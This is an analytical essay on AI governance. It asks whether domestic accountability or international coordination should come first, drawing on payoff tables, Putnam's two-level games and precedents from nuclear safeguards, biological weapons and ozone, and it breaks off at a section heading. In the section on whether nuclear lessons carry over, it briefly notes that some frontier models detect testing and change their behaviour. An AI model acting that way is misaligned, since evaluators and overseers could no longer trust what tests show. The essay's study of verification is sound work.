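# Domestic accountability and international coordination in AI governance: which comes first, and whether either can come in time

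## The two problems and the possible orders

In late September 2026, the United States government took two steps on artificial intelligence within a week. First, Washington and Beijing announced a channel for AI incidents, with a dialogue to follow in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Then, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short list of voluntary promises about controls and audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for all AI.

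These steps addressed two different problems. The first, domestic accountability, is how to make AI developers and the government itself answerable within one state, so that they must report what they do, have someone else judge it, and face consequences. The second, international coordination, is how to get states to adjust their conduct towards AI together, through measures ranging from talks and incident warnings to common standards and mutual limits. Most of the argument about both concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and whatever goes wrong with them may not stay in one country.

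Domestic accountability and international coordination may be separate problems, or each may contain part of the other. It is also unclear which a government should take on first, and whether it can finish either while the technology still resembles what it set out to govern. About half a century ago, David Collingridge described this timing problem as a double bind in the control of any new technology, and Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* applies it to AI. Early on, control would be easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and costly. With frontier AI, the time between those two points may be shorter than a legislature needs to pass a law.

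### What each problem consists of

Accountability is easy to promise but hard to define, so for any arrangement it helps to ask who reports to whom, what standard they are judged by, and what sanction they face if they fall short.

The developer usually does the reporting, but a military or intelligence agency may also train or run frontier models, and rules that cover only companies leave it out. The choice of recipient matters too. A safety team can report to its chief executive, the board, an auditor paid by the company, a regulator or the public, and each can act on bad news in different ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the recipient under the White House Accord as an independent committee of the company's own board. The Accord creates no new legal duties.

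Companies have so far mostly written their own safety standards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents set out how a developer will manage risks as its models grow more capable. They differ in which risks they cover, where they place the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and what the company must do when a model reaches one. If a developer decides that a risk is acceptable, there is no established mechanism for checking that decision before release. So even a company that reports fully and honestly can be judged by a standard it wrote itself.

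People disagree more sharply about sanctions. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", wants product liability to discipline AI companies instead of an approval regime. An approval regime requires a company to get a permit before releasing a product, while liability makes the company pay afterwards if somebody is harmed and sues successfully. Liability spares the government from having to judge models in advance, which is an advantage while the tests for judging them are poor. But it is weak where the harm would exceed anything the company could pay, and those are the harms that make people talk about treaties.

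Coordination comes in steps, and the steps make very different demands on each state's own institutions.

| Step | What the states do | What each needs at home |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Officials with a mandate; no new law |
| Warnings | Tell each other of a serious AI incident | A fast way for the government to learn of incidents inside companies |
| Common standards | Use the same tests, thresholds or reporting forms | Technical staff to write them; to apply them, a body that can require and check |
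| Mutual limits | Hold back some kinds of development or deployment | Legal power to stop a developer or a state agency, and evidence that the other side will accept |

Governments start with talks because talks require almost no domestic preparation. Two governments can also open a line for warnings without passing any law, but each can pass on only what it knows. Bengio and colleagues describe a lack of incident reporting in AI so serious that nobody can say how well current safety practices work. If neither government hears from its own laboratories, a hotline between them would carry little that newspapers have not already reported.

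In the most extensive form of coordination, a government that accepts a limit on frontier training is making a promise about the conduct of private firms. It needs the power to keep that promise, and its counterpart needs a way to verify that it does. But that power need not be accountable. A government could order a laboratory by decree to stop training and meet its treaty obligation while answering to no one, which would leave the domestic problem unsolved. The two problems therefore require some of the same tools, and more of them the further coordination goes, but solving one does not solve the other.

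### What coordination buys, and what it costs

Bengio and colleagues list four problems that are harder for countries to manage without strong international coordination. The most basic is cross-border externalities, which are harms to people outside the developer's country. The second is regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm relocates to escape stricter rules. Third, countries differ widely in their capacity to govern AI, so a weak regulator in one country leaves a gap in protection for everyone. Finally, incompatible national standards fragment markets and can make safety measures less effective.

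All four also limit what domestic accountability can do alone. Even an excellent, well-enforced national law will not reach a model trained abroad whose effects arrive over the internet. Of the "notable" AI models that the research group Epoch AI recorded for 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, in the figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. For nearly every other government, the developers it would most like to question are in another country's jurisdiction.

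Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, he points out that cancer-detection algorithms trained on data from rich countries misdiagnose patients elsewhere because the data never included their skin tones and disease profiles. Governments have responded by building their own regimes, which differ from one another. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and sector rules, while Brazil has a risk-based bill before its legislature. Oweke thinks these differences make it harder for everyone to settle who is responsible when a harm crosses a border. If that is right, more national rules can mean less accountability for cross-border harms, and a new domestic law is not necessarily a step towards a common one.

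Coordination also has drawbacks. It constrains national sovereignty and leaves each country less room to fit the rules to its own culture, economy and institutions. It can involve long negotiations among countries whose priorities and values differ. It also reduces regulatory experimentation, which bears directly on the question of order. If states agree on a standard before any of them has tried one at home, they may lock in one that does not work, and a treaty is harder to amend than a statute. Bengio and colleagues treat where coordination is necessary, and in what form, as an open problem and make no recommendation.

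The steps toward international coordination differ in how much sovereignty states give up. An exchange of views requires them to give up almost none, a shared form for reporting incidents a little, and a limit on training a great deal. States would also haggle longest over a limit on training.

### Four orders

A government that accepts both tasks still has to decide how to arrange them in time.

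A state can put national rules first, binding its own developers before it seeks an agreement with others. The best argument for this order is that other states can rely on its promises only as far as it can enforce them at home. A state with inspectors, reporting duties and a record of using them has something to offer in negotiations and has learned which rules work. This order also requires only the state's own legislature to begin.

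Another possible order puts international agreement first and leaves binding domestic rules until states have settled the terms among themselves. According to Just Security, most states hesitate to regulate AI firmly because they expect innovation to go elsewhere, and those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in using it. The argument is that an agreement would remove the option of moving to a state with looser rules. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow and former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, makes a similar case about proposals for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities without stopping it. Wagman considers action inside companies, action among companies and governments, and a global arrangement that includes China, and concludes that the global arrangement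 is by far the hardest but may decide whether the others can work.

The main argument for doing both in parallel is that it saves time. If, for illustration, a national law takes two years and an international agreement takes three, doing them in parallel takes three years instead of five. The people drafting the law can also tell the negotiators what is practicable while the agreement can still be changed. The drawbacks are that the law and the agreement may turn out to be incompatible, and that both draw on the same small pool of officials who understand the technology.

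The remaining possibility is a conditional commitment, a promise to accept a limit if other named states accept it too. A government that makes one gives up nothing if the others refuse, and it shows publicly what it would do if they agreed. (This differs from the "if-then" commitments that AI companies make, which depend on the capabilities of the company's own model rather than on a rival's conduct.) The weakness is that every state can attach the same condition and then wait for the others to accept the limit first.

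Which argument is stronger depends a good deal on the kind of situation the states are in, and two simple models from political science and game theory help identify which kind it is.

### The prisoner's dilemma between states

In this example, two states, A and B, can each restrain their frontier developers or let them race. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for each state; higher is better.

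| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B shows restraint (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have had 3 if both had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither state is foolish or malicious.

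The two problems differ most plainly in enforcement. Companies inside one country face much the same payoffs as states do, but a legislature can change those payoffs, if it chooses to act, by fining any company that races. No authority has that power over states, so they have to build a substitute from their own threats and promises.

The table also shows that trust alone does not make restraint rational. Wagman writes that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. In the table, though, A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will restrain, because racing gets it 4 instead of 3. Wagman writes that cheating must first be detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough for the cheater, that complying becomes rational.

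Suppose a state is caught and loses 2 points in sanctions or retaliation if it races while the other restrains itself. Racing against a restrained rival now yields 2, which is worse than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing against a racer still yields 2, and restraint against a racer still yields 1. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. If A restrains itself, it can expect 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. If it races, it gets 2 whatever B does. So A should choose restraint when 1 + 2p is greater than 2, which means p is above one half. A's choice now depends on its confidence that B will restrain itself, and verification supplies that confidence.

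Many people who worry about frontier AI believe that racing endangers the racer, since a state whose laboratories lose control of a system may suffer first and worst. If racing always carries an expected loss of 2 points for whoever does it, then racing yields 2 against a restrained rival, where restraint yields 3, and 0 against a racing rival, where restraint yields 1. Restraint is now the better choice whatever B does, and A should pass its own rules without waiting for anyone. Wagman's observation that neither Washington nor Beijing gains from losing control of such systems points in this direction, though she does not recommend unilateral restraint.

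So part of the disagreement about order is a disagreement about risk. People who think the danger falls mostly on whoever builds the system have a reason to favour national rules first. Those who think the danger is modest, or that it falls on everyone whoever builds the system, will see unilateral restraint as giving a rival an advantage. Repeated dealings ease the dilemma in ordinary diplomacy, because a state that cheats this year can expect punishment next year. The threat of punishment deters less if cheating once could bring a lasting lead.

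A conditional commitment changes the same table in another way. If both states can credibly promise to restrain if and only if the other does, the two lopsided cells disappear. The states are left with an easy choice between 3 each and 2 each. Nearly all the difficulty is then in making the promises credible.

### Two-level games

The payoff table treats each state as a single player with one set of preferences, but no government is like that. The political scientist Robert Putnam built a theory on this fact. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) called it fruitless to debate whether domestic politics determines international relations or the reverse, because the answer is "Both, sometimes". He set out to explain when and how each affects the other.

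Putnam started from the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its domestic oil prices rise to world levels. He argued that none of these governments would have adopted its policy without pressure from the others, but that foreign pressure alone would not have been enough. In each country, a faction already wanted the policy for domestic reasons but had been losing the argument, and the summit gave it enough influence to win.

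Based on such cases, Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with their foreign counterparts at one level, and at the other they have to satisfy those at home who can block the deal: a legislature, a ministry, an industry, sometimes the public. Putnam calls this domestic consent ratification, whether it is a formal vote or something much looser. The range of agreements that those at home would accept is the negotiator's win-set, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but domestic politics in one country or the other blocked them.

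The theory also distinguishes two ways an agreement can fail after signature. A state may cheat because it benefits from cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Or a leader may sign in good faith but be unable to deliver because people at home refuse, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. For AI, this is at least as serious a worry as cheating, since a president can promise a limit on training that the legislature then declines to write into law.

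A hypothetical example shows how domestic rules can affect international talks. The strictness of AI rules is rated from 0 (no duties at all) to 10 (a complete halt to frontier training). State A's legislature would accept an agreement anywhere from 2 to 5, and State B's would accept 4 to 8. The two can therefore agree only between 4 and 5, a range so narrow that a small change of mood in either country could end the talks. Now suppose State A passes a domestic law before the talks begin.

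| What A has done at home | A accepts | B accepts | Possible agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 to 5 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 5 |
| Passed a law at level 4 | up to 6 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 6 |
| Passed a law capping strictness at 3 | 2 to 3 | 4 to 8 | None |

Why might a law at level 4 raise A's ceiling to 6? Before the law, an agreement at 6 would have taken A's firms from nothing to 6, and they would have fought it. Afterwards they already bear most of that cost. The auditors are in place and the reports go out every quarter, so the agreement asks only for the last two steps. The firms may even want it, because it would put their foreign competitors under a burden that they now carry alone. (A's floor probably rises as well, since a legislature has little reason to sign something weaker than its own law. In this example that changes nothing, because B would not go below 4 anyway.)

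That outcome is not certain. A law at 4 could also use up the legislature's patience with the subject. Or the agreement might require a different kind of rule, with different tests and forms, and not just a stricter one. Firms that had just paid for one system would then resist paying for a second. This is the Safety Report's interoperability problem within a single country.

Advocates of passing national rules first tend to overlook the bottom row, where a domestic law closes off an agreement. If A's legislature decides that nobody in the country may face rules stricter than 3, its negotiators have nothing to offer B, even if they personally want a deal. A domestic law matters for coordination because it can widen or narrow the range of deals the legislature will accept.

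### The bargaining chip

A serious objection to acting first, even with a good home law, is that A restrains its own developers without getting anything from B in return. Once A has committed itself to restraint, it can no longer offer that restraint in exchange for B's. B's best reply in the original payoff table is then to race, which gives it a payoff of 4.

In a subtler version, which follows from Putnam's theory, a narrow win-set helps a negotiator, because one who can truthfully say that the legislature will never go beyond 5 cannot be pushed to 6. If the home law raises the legislature's limit to 6, a deal becomes more likely, but B can now hold out for a stricter one. A government that wanted an agreement at 4 may then regret having made its legislature so flexible.

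Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, come closest to this view in the late-2026 debate. They expect China to reject any pacing deal that would leave it permanently in second place, so they want the United States to be ready to use the threat of throttling trade to get a mutual one. The leverage they have in mind comes from trade, however, and an American law on audits or incident reports would not use any of it up.

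That suggests the objection is strong for limits on development, since a rival gains directly when the other side slows down, but much weaker for reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. B gains little when A's companies must report accidents to A's government. If anything, these rules make a later bargain easier, because they produce records A could use to show that it is keeping its word. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Wagman thinks even they could provide part of the technical basis for an agreement, although she stresses that they solve the problem inside the laboratory, not the one between strategic rivals.

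A legislature could combine the two approaches in a single statute. Reporting and auditing requirements would apply at once, and limits on training would take effect only when named other states adopted the same limits. A would then have domestic accountability early and keep its bargaining chip. But when B announces that it has met the condition, somebody has to decide whether that is true, using evidence that A's legislature will believe.

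## Atomic energy and biological weapons: treaties and the national systems beneath them

The United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946 contained a condition of this kind. It barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards against atomic weapons existed. Congress never made the declaration. It wrote the Act while American officials were drafting a plan to put atomic energy under the United Nations, which makes 1945–46 the closest precedent for a government working on domestic law and international control at the same time.

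### Which front first

President Truman put domestic law first. In a message to Congress of 3 October 1945 (Truman Library, 1945), he discussed both domestic and international policy and called the domestic side "the first and most urgent step". His reasons were largely practical. The government had two vast plants, and many of the people who ran them were thinking of leaving because nobody could tell them what the policy would be. Truman wanted a law whatever happened in international talks, but he did not want to delay the talks either. He proposed to open them with Britain and Canada before the United Nations was operating.

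Four months later he also made the usual case for putting national rules first. He wrote to Senator Brien McMahon, in a letter also held in the Truman Library (1946), that good domestic controls would help bring about a safe international arrangement. He added that the new American commission should be able to carry out immediately any agreement on inspection or on the production of bomb material.

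Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was more concerned with the order of concessions, and insisted that the United States disclose no secrets until international control was in place, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. In polls from late September 1945 that OSTI cites, some 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen questioned also objected to sharing atomic secrets with other nations. In Putnam's terms, the American win-set excluded any deal that began with disclosure.

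The army and Truman backed the first bill before Congress, the May–Johnson bill. According to the American Physical Society (APS), scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, organised against it. They wanted civilian control, thought the secrecy rules would damage science, and argued that the world needed international control of the weapons. Truman dropped the bill as its support fell away, and McMahon introduced a replacement on 20 December 1945. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, opposed the new bill because he found its security provisions weak and the military's role too small. The Senate passed the bill in June 1946, the House passed a version in July, and Truman signed the Act on 1 August. By then the security rules had become strict. In The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in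 Atomic Bill*, the Harvard physicist Wendell Furry called the bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been".

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* went further in domestic accountability than anything now on offer for AI. It made all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) government property. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission owned nearly all the plants that made it. Contractors had to report to the Commission and submit to frequent inspection, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw the Commission. The public had much less information, because the Act made passing on "restricted data" punishable by prison and, in the worst cases, death.

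### The plan for the United Nations

On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an atomic energy commission without a dissenting vote. The American proposal to the commission began with a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a board of technical consultants under David Lilienthal, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In their report of March 1946, the consultants concluded that inspecting national plants would never be enough. The early steps in making reactor fuel and bomb material are the same, so a state could go a long way towards a bomb without doing anything visibly wrong. The consultants proposed that a UN authority own the mines and run every dangerous activity, leaving only the safe ones to states.

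Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan, changed it before he did so on 14 June. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a proposal of his own five days later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the proposals, which differ largely over what should happen first.

| | First step | Who runs dangerous work | How violators are dealt with |
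|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Set up the UN authority; American plants and bombs follow in phases | The UN authority, mines included | No automatic punishment; plants spread among countries as insurance against a breakdown |
| Baruch, June 1946 | A survey of resources, including Soviet ones | The UN authority, with mining and refining left to private firms | Swift punishment, with no Security Council veto |
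| Gromyko, June 1946 | A ban, with all bombs destroyed within three months | States | National laws set the penalties; the veto stays |

Each side wanted the other to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed where its uranium was while the United States still had its bombs, and Washington could have backed out midway and lost little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its arsenal before anyone had built a system to check on other countries.

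Gromyko's proposal relied on domestic law to enforce an international agreement. That can work against a company or an official that breaks the rules, but it does very little when the likely violator is the government. In the Soviet Union of 1946, no court or parliament could have punished the government.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The delegates produced two more reports and suspended their talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

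Leneice Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for a House committee, found that the Act may have both helped and hurt the chances of a treaty. Civilian control, and a section under which any later treaty would override the Act, may have shown foreigners that the United States was ready for an agreement, but the secrecy rules may have made them doubt that it would ever give up its monopoly. The Act probably didn't matter much, though, because Gromyko had put forward his incompatible plan six weeks before Truman signed the Act. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes, and that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. That makes it hard to accept one of the lessons for AI in Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), that the best people can negotiate in the best faith and still get nowhere. Some of the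 Americans who drafted the March report did believe in it, but the later negotiations were hardly a test of what good faith can achieve.

### Britain shut out

The Act did far more visible damage to relations with Britain, an ally. Britain had started the first concerted bomb programme and during the war moved its expertise into the Manhattan Project as a junior partner, but the Act made no exception for it. Section 10 forbade exchanges on industrial uses with "other nations", and other clauses kept the Commission from supplying fissionable material to any foreign government.

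Britain built a bomb anyway and tested it in October 1952. Congress had already passed *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed the Commission to share some restricted data with other nations under conditions. Wide exchange of weapons information resumed only with a treaty in July 1958, twelve years after the Act and some months after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The old rule remains in the U.S. Code, where *42 USC 2161* bars exchanges of restricted data until an international arrangement has established effective safeguards, although it now lists exceptions.

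So the same statute contained one section that prepared for an international agreement and another that obstructed it. The section letting a treaty override the Act would take effect only if a treaty was made. The secrecy rule applied from the start, to allies and rivals alike, so officials could no longer use information to bargain with Britain. Anyone drafting an AI law with later negotiations in mind could usefully check which clauses would apply before an agreement is reached.

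### How inspectors check a state's books

The next attempt was much less ambitious. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, owned no mines and ran no national power plants. It uses safeguards to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), these at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. A committee met in 1970 to write the standard safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153. According to an IAEA article, the committee members' basic idea was that a national organisation in each state would provide the foundation for the international checks.

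Paragraph 1 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) requires the state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Paragraph 7 requires the state to set up and maintain its own system to account for and control that material, and the inspectors' work depends on this system.

First the state sends the agency the design of each plant, and the two agree on the points at which someone can measure what goes in and out. The operator then records every receipt and shipment, and the national authority sends reports drawn from those records to the IAEA. At intervals the operator takes stock, and a simple sum shows whether anything is missing:

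material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a hypothetical plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg, so it should hold 210 kg according to its books. If a stocktaking finds 209.4 kg, measurement error may well explain the 0.6 kg gap. A gap of 10 kg would be more serious, because the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

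An operator who is stealing plutonium for the state will record that nothing is missing. Inspectors therefore compare the plant's records with the state's reports, and the state's reports with those of its trading partners. They also measure some of the material themselves. Suppose a store's records list 100 cans holding 1 kg each, but someone has emptied eight of them. The inspectors pick 25 cans at random. They miss the theft only if all eight empty cans are among the 75 they don't check. The chance of that is 75/100 × 74/99 × … × 68/93, or about 9%, so checking a quarter of the cans gives them about a 91% chance of detecting the theft.

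The sample works only because the state's own accounts list what each can should contain, which gives inspectors something to check the metal against.

The method has limits even in the field it was designed for. A plant that handles 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within half a per cent has an uncertainty of 25 kg, enough for about three bombs, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. A thief could also take a little plutonium from every can, and inspectors would need better instruments to detect this, rather than a larger sample of cans.

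Most states built such a system only after an agreement required it, which matters for the question of order. Article 7 of Iran's agreement, which the IAEA published, repeats the standard duty almost word for word, and recent IAEA guidance still refers to helping states establish their accounting systems. The United States had required records and inspections at home since 1946, but much of the world made the agreement first, then built a national system, and then was inspected. National rules and the international agreement were linked 26 years after Baruch's speech.

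Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares five arrangements for AI with the IAEA, which it uses as a model, and finds that none of the five divides the work between levels of government as clearly. The IAEA verifies and reports, while each state regulates its own plants and guards its own material. Rost rates the IAEA's accountability as strong and its power to correct a violation as strained. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 by giving notice, and the IAEA's board found Iran in breach only in June 2025, years after the violations.

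Two gaps in nuclear safeguards bear directly on AI. The first is that inspectors concentrated for decades on what states declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it had a full safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline to sign it. The second is that the states with the most dangerous programmes answer least to the international system. The five recognised nuclear powers never had to accept the same terms as other states. Britain does let inspectors in, but its agreement, as the UK government (2018) published it, allows exclusions for national security.

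### A treaty with nothing underneath

Biological weapons took a different course. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, asking nothing in return. His advisers thought such weapons added little for a country with a nuclear arsenal, and they worried that poorer states could copy them cheaply. In the payoff table, restraint was the better choice for the United States whatever the Soviet Union did. Nixon's renunciation also made a treaty easier to reach. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975.

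The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it did not set up an inspectorate or a system of accounts for inspectors to check. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the treaty and then expanded their programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

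Domestic implementation was also weak in countries that complied with the Convention. The Convention requires each state to ban the weapons on its own territory through its own constitutional processes, but it sets no deadline. The United States did not make the ban part of its criminal law until May 1990, when President Bush signed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. For fifteen years, the government had complied with the Convention without applying the ban to its citizens. Other countries were in no position to object, since no inspection depended on that law. Under the nuclear agreements, inspectors discover that a national system is missing as soon as they ask for its accounting records.

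The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no verification system partly because biological material is hard to track. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium does not multiply, but anthrax does, so a laboratory can lose a trace of it, report a perfect balance and still have given someone the start of an arsenal. The equipment for making biological weapons is also hard to tell apart from a vaccine maker's. States later tried to add a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its companies and its biological defence work.

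### Does any of this carry over to AI?

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the research, and that people disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the critics miss the purpose of the comparison, because if a nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is useful to know why.

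The most damaging difference is that AI is harder to inspect. Rost notes that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, while AI capabilities have no equivalent. Testing can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some frontier models can also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Assessing an advanced AI system may also require an inspector as intelligent as the system, a problem that does not arise with plutonium.

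One reply is to count computer chips instead. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker, who argues that if inspectors focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance, the problem may be no bigger than ones arms control has handled before. Inspectors could then account for chips as they do for plutonium and find out whether any were missing, but not how the rest had been used. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next, so inspectors would also need records of use. Companies hold those records, and a state could pass them on only if its own law required companies to keep them and hand them over, so this part of the nuclear lesson holds up fairly well against the objections.

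A finished model is more like the anthrax. Someone can copy its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, without removing the original, so the records still balance. Hatz reports the point that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel, but the biological parallel is close and discouraging. Accounting might therefore help with limits on training, which takes a great many chips, but do little about a model that has already left its owner's control.

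Ownership also matters. Congress could nationalise fissionable material in 1946 with little opposition because the government had paid for the industry and already owned the plants. Zaidi and Dafoe list private development first among the ways AI differs from atomic energy. A government that wants to regulate AI has to make firms answer to it, a problem Congress largely avoided by leaving no private owners. Congress still had to decide who would oversee the government, and it chose a committee that did much of its work in secret.

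The inspectors' thresholds for plutonium have held because a bomb needs about as much of it today as when the standard agreement was new, but a limit on computing power set today would loosen each year as developers learned to do more with the same chips. Zaidi and Dafoe add that enlarging a nuclear arsenal adds little strategic value once it can survive an attack and strike back, and they see no such plateau for AI. Hatz reports a related argument, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If AI has no plateau, the leader may never think a limit is in its interest.

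*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and monitoring for violations. This answers the last common objection, that the IAEA failed and so offers nothing worth copying. Its history also supports starting small. The Soviet Union blocked a UN authority that would have run all the dangerous work itself, and just over a decade later states accepted inspectors for a few reactors. Signore Galilei similarly argues that, for AI, partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. But the inspectors of the late 1950s had years to widen their remit while the physics of the bomb stayed the same.

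## Ozone and bank capital: two cases in which national rules came first

Most states built their nuclear accounting systems because an agreement required them to. But for ozone and bank capital, the United States set rules for its own companies first, and an international agreement followed nine years later for ozone and less than five years later for banks. In both cases, American companies complained that the domestic rules sent business to foreign rivals, and their complaints ended up helping the negotiators.

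### The aerosol ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had over half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont's customers acted before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer brands followed. In 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols.

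Few other countries went as far as the United States. European governments rejected the American approach, so their producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reports that world CFC production fell, then began rising again in the early 1980s. By 1986 it had returned to its mid-1970s level.

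The ban did change what American producers stood to gain from a treaty. They had already borne the cost of giving up spray cans, and a worldwide limit would impose that cost on their European rivals too, much as the firms in the hypothetical State A come to favour an agreement once they are subject to a law at level 4. At first, though, the American producers concentrated on stopping a second domestic rule. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses. The proposal stalled as producers and users formed a lobby against it, new scientific reports cut the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4%, and the incoming Reagan administration was reluctant to regulate further. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, since no customer would pay more for them while CFCs were on sale.

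### A lawsuit with a deadline

In the stalled proposal, the EPA had stated that CFC emissions were a significant and growing threat to health. The Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate any substance that it expected to damage the ozone layer in a way that could endanger the public. In November 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA's statement had triggered this duty. The EPA settled. Under the court's order, as a judge later modified it, the agency had to propose rules, or explain why it would not, by 1 December 1987, and make a final decision by 1 August 1988.

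The order left the EPA free to decide against new rules. But Colson (1987), in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, passed on a State Department assessment that a court would overturn a decision to do nothing, given what the agency had already said about the danger. American companies therefore faced a probable rule in 1988 that would bind only them. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024), which draws on declassified papers, the State Department used this prospect to argue within the government for a treaty.

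DuPont changed its position in September 1986, when it publicly accepted a limit on worldwide CFC emissions, asked that any further American rules be consistent with international agreements, and estimated that substitutes could reach the market in about five years if somebody supplied the incentive. Maxwell and Briscoe explain the commercial reasons. The two main CFCs were earning little by then. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them, but there would be a market for them only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs everywhere. DuPont also preferred a weaker international regime to a stricter domestic one.

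It is unclear how much of this was due to the lawsuit and how much to the science. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and DuPont's own researchers calculated in 1986 that growing production would cause serious ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that science, politics and profit were all necessary. That seems right, but it leaves open whether DuPont would have moved in 1986 without a court deadline ahead of it.

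### Framework first, numbers later

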